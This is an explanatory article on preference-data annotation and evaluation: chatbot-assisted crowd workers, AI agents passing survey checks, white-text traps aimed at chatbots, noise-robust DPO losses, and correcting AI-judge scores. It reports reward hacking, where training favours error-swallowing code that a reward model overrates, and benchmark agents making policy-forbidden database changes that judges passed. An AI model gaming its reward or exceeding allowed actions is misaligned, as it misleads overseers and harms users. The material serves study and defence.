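An annotator paid by the item can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. This could improve accuracy on some tasks, but the team would be paying for human judgement it didn't get. Annotators who copy the same chatbot also share its mistakes. If a share f of annotators copy one chatbot that is as accurate as they are, the correlation between two annotators' errors is f². This is negligible when f is 1%, but about 0.12 when f is 34%, and then even an unlimited number of labels would be worth only about nine independent ones.

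Estimates of how common this is differ widely. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers had seen AI-written answers. Nine of all 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

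The newest and most direct measurement is much lower. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used the chatbot at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. Of the workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Both this figure and the earlier estimates may be right, because the earlier ones mostly counted people rather than submissions, or looked at tasks that are easy to do with AI, such as summarising text.

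The 1% figure is less reassuring for the programming team. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use AI in longer and better-paid studies, and the team's task, ten minutes of comparing code at a programmer's wage, is both. They could see only ChatGPT use, and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, so the estimate may miss some AI use. On the other hand, they studied only regular ChatGPT users, which probably pushes the estimate up.

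Asking for ratings instead of text doesn't solve the problem. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen. Prohibiting AI doesn't seem to deter people much either. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 assisted submissions where the instructions explicitly banned AI and the client had decided whether to pay, and the clients paid for all 60.

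Professional annotators also use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, one of whom said colleagues used AI "all the time" and lost their jobs over it. Reviewers are instructed to look at the overall pattern rather than use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. Another contractor admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Test questions should expose someone who answers at random, but a saboteur who recognises them can answer them correctly.

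Some people go further and let an AI agent do the whole task. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents take the same survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but different checks caught different agents. The widely used bot detector reCAPTCHA flagged two commercial agents on every run and never flagged three others. A check that logged attempts to paste text caught two agents on every run and never caught the other seven. Three agents ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the most expensive of the nine cost $1.81 per survey. Human participants received £0.75, about a dollar, so most of the agents could have been run at a profit, ignoring hardware and setup.

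For now, such agents seem rare. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate, from a study by Prolific, that they make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and hasn't let outsiders test its detector. A separate test, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), found that 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. It isn't clear how long such a check will keep working, and it doesn't stop a real person from watching the video and then asking a chatbot for the answers.

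Hidden instructions are another common trap. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) caught an annotator using a language model in a pilot, then added white text to the annotation document that people wouldn't notice but a chatbot would read if someone pasted in the whole task. In Rilla and colleagues' survey, near-white instructions to insert certain content caught one agent in one of its 40 runs. That survey tested agents reading a web page, so it doesn't show that white text fails when people copy a task into a chatbot, but the team shouldn't rely on white text alone.

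Rilla and colleagues found that free-text answers were the best way to tell agents from people. The programming team could therefore ask for a one-sentence reason on some pairs, which would also help to explain disagreements. But text is weak evidence against any one person. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 64% of the researchers who had seen AI-written answers relied on writing style to spot them and 64% on suspiciously fast work, and both can lead to false accusations. Since a few people account for most AI use, the team will learn more by tracking each annotator's speed, reasons and test results over many items than by examining items one at a time.

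### Sending each item to the right annotator

The team can save labels by asking two people about each pair and a third only when they disagree. This gives the same majority as buying three labels every time, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. With annotators who are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, it takes 2.32 labels per pair on average instead of 3, a saving of 23%. Repetition then beats labelling new pairs once producing a pair costs more than about 0.8 times the price of a label, down from 1.7 times.

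When two crowd workers disagree, the team could also ask an expert. The table assumes that crowd workers cost $12 an hour and experts $110, that every label takes ten minutes, and that experts are right 95% of the time on all pairs. The last column uses the earlier example, in which crowd workers do well on 73% of the pairs but are right 40% of the time on the rest.

| Labels for each pair | Independent errors, all pairs equally hard | Some pairs fool most crowd workers |
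|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 80% for $2.00 | 80% for $2.00 |
| Five crowd workers | 94% for $10.00 | 81% for $10.00 |
| Two crowd workers, plus an expert if they disagree | 94% for $9.87 | 89% for $7.67 |
| One expert | 95% for $18.33 | 95% for $18.33 |

When errors are independent, five crowd workers do about as well as the mixed plan for about the same price. The expert makes a difference when crowd workers share mistakes, because the hard pairs also produce more disagreement and so are sent to the expert more often. Even then, both crowd workers choose the same wrong answer on nearly a tenth of all pairs, and those pairs never reach the expert.

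An AI model can help decide which items need human labels. Liao and colleagues used a classifier's prediction and any human labels collected so far to estimate the risk of mislabeling each image. They requested another label only while that risk was above a threshold. In simulations, this procedure reached 87% accuracy with an average of 0.98 labels per image, compared with 47% without the classifier. In a small experiment with human labels, it reached 91% accuracy with half as many labels as an earlier method needed.

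The newest design is for teams that want to estimate an average, such as how often a policy succeeds, and don't need a correct label for every item. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a charity's notes on its meetings with homeless people. A language model could label all of the roughly 40,000 notes, but it understated people's progress, especially the biggest steps. According to experts, 4.6% of the notes recorded a milestone towards housing, while the model found about 1%. The researchers therefore used expert labels on a subset of the notes to correct the model's results.

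Experts first label a small batch of notes, which shows for which kinds of notes the model's labels are least reliable and would most affect the final estimate. Experts then label more of those notes and fewer of the others. Every note has a known chance of selection, so the calculation can allow for the uneven sampling. Compared with choosing notes at random, this gave equally precise estimates with 26 to 31% fewer expert labels for housing placements and 25 to 28% fewer for progress towards a housing application. On votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the reduction was 37 to 48%. These figures apply when experts can label roughly a third to a half of the data, which is more than many teams can afford.

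In a simplified version, suppose an AI judge is wrong on 2% of 5,000 easy pairs and 30% of 5,000 hard ones, and the team wants to estimate its overall error rate. The best plan is to sample each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its errors, which is 0.14 for the easy pairs and 0.46 for the hard ones, so about 77% of the expert checks should go to the hard pairs. For the same precision, this takes 22% fewer checks than dividing them equally.

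But the team has to know which pairs are hard, and an AI model's confidence is an imperfect guide. If the model labels 7,000 pairs with high confidence and the team accepts them all, no expert will see the bugs that the model reliably overlooks. The team can estimate how many of these labels are wrong by having experts check a random sample. If 10 of 200 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 3% and 9%.

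Routing also works only when an item has a true answer. Gruber and colleagues point out that methods for mixing cheap and expert annotators still assume that each item has a true answer, and treat all other labels as noise. If Ana prefers short code and Ben prefers detailed code, sending the pair to an expert at $110 an hour only adds a third person's preference.

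## Training a model on labels that are partly wrong

A training set will contain mistakes however carefully the team chooses its annotators. Their harm depends on whether they are random or systematic and on the formula the team uses for training.

### From labels to a loss

The formula that turns two scores into a probability, P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A), is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. To fit a reward model to it, developers minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the labels. For one pair, the loss is

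L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the answer the annotator chose, r_l is the score of the other answer, and the margin is r_w − r_l. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same loss without training a separate reward model. In RLHF, a setting called β controls the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible model for a given β and a given set of scores has a known form, given here in simplified notation from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*:

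π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The trained model gives answer y to question x with probability π(y|x), and the starting model does so with probability π₀(y|x). Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Both answers to a question have the same Z, so it cancels out of the margin:

Δ = β log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x))

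DPO puts this margin into the loss above and scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the model predicts that 80% of annotators will prefer B only once the odds of its writing B instead of A have grown about a millionfold. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce growth this large, because they multiply across an answer that can be hundreds of words long.

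### What wrong labels do to the margin

Suppose a share p of careful annotators would choose B, and each label then flips with probability ε. The share of labels for B becomes

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A model that fits these labels perfectly learns a margin of log(p̃/(1 − p̃)). If p is 95%, the margin is 2.94 without noise. With 20% noise, p̃ falls to 77% and the margin to 1.21. With 40% noise, p̃ falls to 59% and the margin to 0.36. But B still scores higher as long as ε is below 50%, because p̃ is then above 50% whenever p is.

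Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive this relationship for both reward models and DPO. It holds for each pair separately, so it also covers systematic errors. If 70% of annotators choose a confident answer with a hidden bug over a plain one that works, the flip rate for such pairs is 70%, and the model learns a margin of 0.85 in favour of the buggy answer.

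The calculation that makes random flips look almost harmless assumes unlimited labels. Most real pairs have only one label, and a large network can memorise the wrong ones, especially if it trains on the same data many times. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, trained a small network to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger, using 10,000 pairs and 100 passes over the data. Its accuracy on new pairs was 89.8% without flips, 73.9% with 20% of the labels flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped.

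### Correcting the loss

If the team knows the noise rate, it can change the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Write L(w, l) for the loss on a pair as labelled and L(l, w) for the loss with the label reversed. We want a combination a × L(w, l) + b × L(l, w) whose average over the flips equals the loss on the correct label. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the two weights have to satisfy

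(1 − ε)a + εb = 1

εa + (1 − ε)b = 0

The first equation makes the loss for the correct order count once, and the second removes the loss for the wrong order. Solving them gives the loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

At 20% noise, robust DPO counts the loss for the observed label 1.33 times and subtracts a third of the loss for the reversed label. For the 95% pair, the model now learns the full margin of 2.94 instead of 1.21. The correction doesn't restore the information that the noise destroyed, so robust DPO needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to guarantee the same performance as with clean labels. This matches the earlier estimate that each such label is worth 0.36 of a clean one.

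Label smoothing looks similar but has a plus sign where robust DPO has a minus:

L_smooth = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

Label smoothing makes the model less confident in every label, which can limit memorisation but further shrinks the margin that noise has already reduced. For a pair where 95% of annotators prefer B, with 20% label noise, the model would predict that 66% prefer B, compared with 77% under ordinary DPO.

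Wang and colleagues leave the labels unchanged and add the flips to the model's prediction. Their loss is equivalent to −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)], which also recovers the margin of 2.94. Nishimori and colleagues don't need to know ε, because they use a symmetric loss, for which L(Δ) + L(−Δ) is constant. One example is the sigmoid loss, L(Δ) = σ(−Δ), where the sum is 1. Its average over random flips is (1 − 2ε)L(Δ) + ε, so the model that minimizes the clean loss also minimizes this average.

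These losses behave very differently when the model contradicts a label. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the margin in its own direction, assuming 20% noise. (This is the slope of the loss, and a negative number means that the label pushes the margin the other way.)

| Loss | Model gives the chosen answer 99% | 50% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
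| Robust DPO | 0.34 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Under DPO, the labels most at odds with the model's predictions have the largest effect on training, and many of those labels are wrong. Robust DPO gives every label a larger effect than DPO does and depends on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones. Under Robust DPO, a label's effect also never falls to zero, so a network that can memorise every label, including the wrong ones, can reduce the loss without limit. The last two losses nearly ignore a label that is strongly at odds with the model's prediction. This helps if the label is wrong, but a model that firmly predicts the wrong answer will learn little from correct labels.

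The team also has to choose a value for ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's dialogue data, and 10% worked best, although published estimates of noise in preference data are mostly higher. They measured performance by accuracy on held-out labels, which presumably contain similar errors. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise does no harm with their loss, and recommend a setting that corresponds to 44% noise. But their proof assumes that every pair has an answer that all annotators would choose if they made no mistakes.

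### Filtering labels and estimating their reliability

Another option is to leave out doubtful pairs. Whether this works depends on where the errors are. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) distinguishes labels flipped at a fixed rate from errors that are more likely when two answers are close in quality. In the second case, an annotator picks the better answer with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/ω), where r_w and r_l are the true scores of the better and worse answers, and a larger ω means more noise. If ω is 1, the annotator is right 95% of the time when the scores differ by 3 points, but only 55% when they differ by 0.2.

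Gao and colleagues tested filtering on both random label flips and errors concentrated in pairs of answers close in quality. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and kept only pairs in which one answer had at least an 80% chance of being better. This removed over half the data but still improved the results when errors were concentrated in close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, which were just as common in clear pairs. Filtering too strictly left too little data. The filter also used the true scores, whereas a real team would have to rely on a reward model trained on noisy labels. They also tried a stronger penalty for drifting and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), which generally didn't help.

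Instead of keeping or dropping a label, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how likely it is to be correct. They adapt the method of Dawid and Skene, but use the language model's own prediction in place of other annotators' labels, so one label per pair is enough. If the model gives the labelled choice probability p and the annotator's estimated reliability is η, the label is correct with probability

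w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Suppose Ana's reliability is 80%. If the model gives her choice a 30% chance of being right, w is 63%. If the model gives it only 5%, w falls to 17%, and training mostly pushes the model towards the other answer. The method then updates Ana's reliability to the average w of her labels and repeats the process.

For their main experiments, Cao and colleagues had no record of who gave each label, so they estimated a single reliability for the whole dataset. With a single reliability, each label affects training exactly as it does under Wang and colleagues' loss, except that their method, RE-PO, estimates the noise rate during training. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for one model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for another. The larger gain depended on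 starting from an assumed reliability of 90%. Starting from 75% or 99% gave win rates of about 31%, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

RE-PO is also partly circular, since the model assesses the same labels it is being trained on. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model has badly mistaken preferences. Like Dawid and Skene's method, RE-PO may also treat the few people who notice a widely overlooked bug as unreliable.

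When several people have labelled each pair, a team can clean the labels before training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate annotators' reliability, infer a label for each pair and then give more weight to pairs with high agreement. When they removed parts of the method, they found that most of the benefit came from the cleaner labels and less from the weighting. The method also filters out pairs it classifies as ambiguous. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows for ambiguity by giving each label a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means the label is reversed, 1 means it is correct and ½ means a tie in which the annotator had to choose.

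### What happened when researchers flipped labels on purpose

Researchers usually measure the effect of label noise by flipping some of the labels in a dataset and training a model on the result. Three studies did this with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and their results differ a lot. Before DPO, all three fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers. This is the starting model in the table.

| | Gao and colleagues | Nishimori and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
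|---|---|---|---|
| Model | T5-Large (770 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Noise before any flips | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Compared with | Starting model | Reference answers | Starting model |
| Judge | The reward model that gave the labels | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
| Win rate, no added noise | See below | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Win rate, 20% flips | See below | 81.8% | 80.4% |
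| Win rate, 40% flips | See below | 79.6% | 69.8% |

Gao and colleagues (2024) report that win rate falls faster as label noise rises. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, going from no flipped labels to 40% flipped led to a total drop of only 4.9 points.

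These figures differ partly because they cover different ranges of noise. At 50% noise, labels carry no information, so DPO can't be expected to improve on the starting model. A win rate that falls slowly up to 40% must therefore fall quickly between 40% and 50%, a range that Nishimori and colleagues didn't test. But the difference in ranges doesn't explain why their win rate fell so slowly up to 40%.

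Noise already in the data could explain why a study starts from a lower win rate, but it doesn't explain why the win rate changes so little as flips are added either. If a share ν of the labels is already wrong and a share f is then flipped, the total noise rate is ν + f − 2νf, because some flips correct existing mistakes. With 30% existing noise, flipping 40% of the labels raises the total to 46%. The range from 30% to 46% includes some of the steepest part of Gao and colleagues' curve, so existing noise should have made the fall larger.

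The way each study measured its results probably explains more. In Gao and colleagues' study, the same reward model labelled the data and judged the results, so the test measured exactly what the labels taught. Nishimori and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare their models' answers with reference answers. GPT-4o-mini may also reward qualities that a model has before preference training, such as fluency, and a recent model might beat many of the reference answers without that training. If their starting model would already have won 75% of the time, the flipped labels removed about half of what DPO had added.

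Wang and colleagues' experiment helps to narrow this down because it used nearly the same model as Nishimori and colleagues', with the same β and learning rate, yet its win rate fell by 15.6 points, about three times as much. Wang and colleagues went over the data three times instead of once, which gives a model more chances to memorise wrong labels, and they compared the model with its own starting point. Either difference could account for the larger fall. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. The effect of using a much smaller and older model in Gao and colleagues' study is also unknown.

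Results for robust DPO also differ between studies. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with 40% of the labels flipped, it scored 84.4%, far above DPO (69.8%) and label smoothing (70.9%) and slightly below their own loss (85.6%). When Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, also with 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO scored 0.99 out of 1 and DPO scored 0.88. But in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, robust DPO scored 79.7%, the same as label smoothing and practically the same as DPO, while their sigmoid loss reached 82.1%.

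A sign error may explain this. In Nishimori and colleagues' appendix, the robust DPO loss has a plus sign where it should have a minus, which turns it into a scaled-up version of label smoothing. If the code has the same error, the experiment didn't test robust DPO. But the error may be only a misprint, because the appendix also swaps the two weights in label smoothing. Code that followed that formula would have trained the model towards the worse answers at low noise rates.

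Without artificial flips, the benefit of robust DPO is less clear. It beat DPO by 2.6 points in an experiment by Wang and colleagues and tied with it in one by Nishimori and colleagues. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, it lost to DPO by 3.5 points on one model and 0.4 on the other. Artificial flips match the kind of error that robust DPO assumes, but people's mistakes may follow a different pattern.

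Gao and colleagues also found that random flips and errors concentrated in close pairs were about equally harmful at the same noise rate. Wang and colleagues got similar results. With 40% noise, DPO on a smaller model won 58.2% of comparisons when flips were random and 56.4% when they were more common in close pairs. But neither study simulated annotators who share a false belief that leads them, for example, to prefer the answer with the hidden bug. A team that measures 20% noise therefore can't use these curves to estimate its likely loss in performance unless it also knows that its annotators' errors are mostly random.

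### When annotators disagree without being wrong

All the corrected losses treat minority labels as probable mistakes. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers, 30% prefer detailed ones and nobody has made an error. A model trained with DPO would learn that 70% prefer the short answer. With an assumed noise rate of 20%, robust DPO and Wang and colleagues' loss would both raise that figure to 83%. With Wang and colleagues' recommended setting, the model would treat any majority above 56% as unanimous, and with the sigmoid loss it would treat any majority that way, however small.

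Estimating reliability can have the same effect. Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, which records who gave each label, and estimated a reliability for each of its 227 annotators. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for the other. But much of the disagreement in MultiPref may come from taste, so some annotators with low estimated reliability may have been careless and others may have had unusual tastes. We can't tell which from the higher win rates, because the AI judge used to measure them also favors some kinds of answers.

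In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when a dataset pools labels from people with conflicting preferences, the scores learned by the ordinary Bradley–Terry model rank answers by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. If every answer is compared with every other equally often, the model fits best when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so answers with more wins get higher scores.

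Suppose users can get a bare function, a commented function or a step-by-step tutorial, and 60% of them prefer these in that order. The other 40% like the commented function best, then the tutorial, then the bare function.

| Answer | Preferred to the bare function | Preferred to the commented function | Preferred to the tutorial | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare function | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
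| Commented function | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Tutorial | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the commented function the highest score, although 60% of users would choose the bare function over either alternative. That may be a reasonable compromise. But if the developers had left the tutorials out of the data, the bare function would have scored higher, because users prefer it to the commented one by 60% to 40%. The result depends partly on which answers the developers happened to compare. Votes also don't record how much people care, so a slight preference among 60% of users outweighs a strong one among the other 40%.

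A single score per answer can't show whether people are divided. Two answers may have equal scores because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the annotators strongly prefer each one. In practice, reward models often give contested answers quite different scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings. The answers' predicted scores differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Skywork, a large published reward model, gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of being preferred on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called ties.

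One likely cause is taking a majority vote before training, which gives a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote the same label. Training on every individual label made the models less decisive. For one MultiPref reward model, the average probability fell from 66% to 58% on ties, but also from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues found that the models still didn't separate divided pairs from agreed ones.

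They therefore trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In a simple version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a random annotator prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the two scores vary independently. An answer that everyone rates 3 and one that half rate 1 and half rate 5 have the same mean, but the second has a much larger spread. Developers could use the spread to decide when a model should ask what the user wants instead of learning one group's favourite.

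Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well their models detected divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Their models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models. This is a considerable improvement in detecting disagreement, but it doesn't by itself show that a language model trained with such rewards would serve users better. The method also needs several people's labels for at least part of the data, so a team that buys one label per pair can't learn the spread directly.

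### Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

RLHF creates a problem beyond how accurately a model learns from its labels, because it trains the language model to get high scores from a reward model. Answers can score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them, and training favours both.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain code that catches every error and returns a plausible value instead of failing. Such code looks robust, so annotators tend to approve it, and the reward model scores it one point too high. For simplicity, suppose all other answers get the same score. If the reward model is wrong only about pairs that include the bad code, it is still right on about 98% of random pairs.

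If the team generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will choose the bad code whenever at least one answer contains it. The chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n answers, which is 18% for 20 answers and 99% for 500. Training can have an even stronger effect. In the formula for the best possible RLHF model, an extra point multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, and the share of bad code grows from 1% to 99.6%. With β = 0.5, it grows only to 7%, but a larger β also limits how much the model can learn from correct scores.

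In a 2023 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised answers against a small model, the scores it gave kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The small models had learned to predict the large one's choices among ordinary answers, but optimisation produced answers unlike those.

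Wang and colleagues' results suggest that noisy labels make this worse. They used a reward model to choose the best of 20 answers, then compared that answer with the starting model's default. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answer won 63.4% of the time with no added noise but 43.9% with 40% of the labels flipped, so the default was better more often than not. The sampled answers may have been weaker than the default on average, which would also lower this figure. When they used the reward model for full reinforcement learning, the flips lowered the trained model's win rate from 55.0% to 48.5%. With 40% of the labels flipped, their corrected loss raised the two win rates to 58.2% and 56.5%. On the other model and dataset they tested, choosing the best of 20 still helped despite the flips.

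A corrected loss can reduce the part of this problem that random errors cause, but it can't remove a preference that annotators share. The usual accuracy test may not reveal such a preference either. A random sample of 200 answers from the starting model would contain about two with the bad code, and annotators might approve of both. After training with β = 0.1, nearly all of the answers in a new sample of 200 would contain it. The team should therefore collect new labels on the trained model's answers, especially the highest-scoring ones, and run the code as well as ask people which answer they prefer.

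## Using AI judges and correcting for their errors

After each round of training, the programming team wants to know how many of the new model's answers work. Having people check 10,000 answers, at ten minutes each, would cost between $50,000 and $183,000 each time. An AI judge is much cheaper. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4 cents per 1,000 for JEV, a service that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. At that price, GPT-6 Astra would judge all 10,000 answers for about $120.

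Many of an AI judge's errors are systematic, so judging more answers makes the score more precise without making it more accurate. Teams therefore keep a small sample of human labels and use it to correct the score.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be the true share of answers that work. The judge passes a share s of the working answers and a share α of the broken ones, so its overall pass rate q is

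q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. For the programming team, the procedure might go like this:

1. Draw 200 of the model's answers at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find that 120 work and 80 don't.
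2. Run the judge on the same 200 answers. It passes 108 of the 120 working ones, so s is 90%, and 24 of the 80 broken ones, so α is 30%.
3. Run the judge on 5,000 other answers. It passes 66% of them.
4. Correct the score: (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60%.
5. Calculate a confidence interval.

The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/m₀] / (s − α)²

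where n is the number of answers that only the judge has seen, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of working and broken answers in the human sample. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the first term. The team's 95% interval is 60% plus or minus 8.9 points, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

The programming team would need more than 700 human labels for an interval narrower than ten points. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 are enough, but in that example the judge passes 30% of the answers and α is also 30%, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below it.

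This judge overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates models that are right more often. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true difference of ten points appears as six.

### A judge that passes almost everything

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark where AI agents handle airline and retail requests. The agents could change database records, and a written policy specified which changes were allowed. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript and passed or failed the agent. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, which Im weighted to represent all 2,160.

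On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. It is tempting to use 39.9% as α, which would turn an observed pass rate of 70% into a true rate of about 52%. But the two figures are shares of all conversations. Together with the 58.4% on which the judge and the people agreed, they add up to 100%. People failed 43.2% of the conversations and passed 56.8%, so

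α = 0.399/0.432 = 92%

s = 1 − 0.018/0.568 = 97%

A judge with these error rates would pass 92% of an agent's conversations if all of them were bad and 97% if all were good, so it could never produce a pass rate of 70%. With only 120 human labels, the five-point gap could be due to chance, and if s and α are equal, the correction has no solution.

The best judge in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed about 30% of the requests the agent handled wrongly (α) and about 77% of those it handled correctly (s). With these error rates, a pass rate of 70% would mean the agent was right about 85% of the time, and an agent that was right 90% of the time would get a pass rate of only 72%. On Im's conversations the two kinds of error happened to cancel, so the judge's raw pass rate was almost the same as the people's.

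In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct in every respect. A simple rule, which checked only whether the agent's decision to change the database or not matched what the task called for, caught all 11 and failed 2 of the 55. However, the rule requires someone to record in advance which tasks call for a change.

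Asking the judge again would not have helped. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice.

### Prediction-powered inference

The programming team would have gotten a more precise estimate by using its 200 human labels without the judge. The labels alone give 60%, plus or minus 6.8 points, while the corrected score has a margin of plus or minus 8.9 points. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate directly how many answers work.

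Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. It starts with the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge was too generous in the human sample:

θ = q_large − (q_sample − h)

Here h is the share of the sample that people passed. The judge passed 66% of the sample and people passed 60%, so the team subtracts six points from 66%. A later version, PPI++, adds a setting λ that controls how much the judge counts:

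θ = h + λ(q_large − q_sample)

If λ is 0, the team ignores the judge, and if λ is 1, the method is ordinary PPI. The team can use its sample to estimate the λ that gives the smallest variance. In this case, that λ is about 0.62.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 answers | 66% | ±1.3 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 60% | ±8.9 points |
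| PPI | 60% | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.4 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but its interval doesn't contain the true value.

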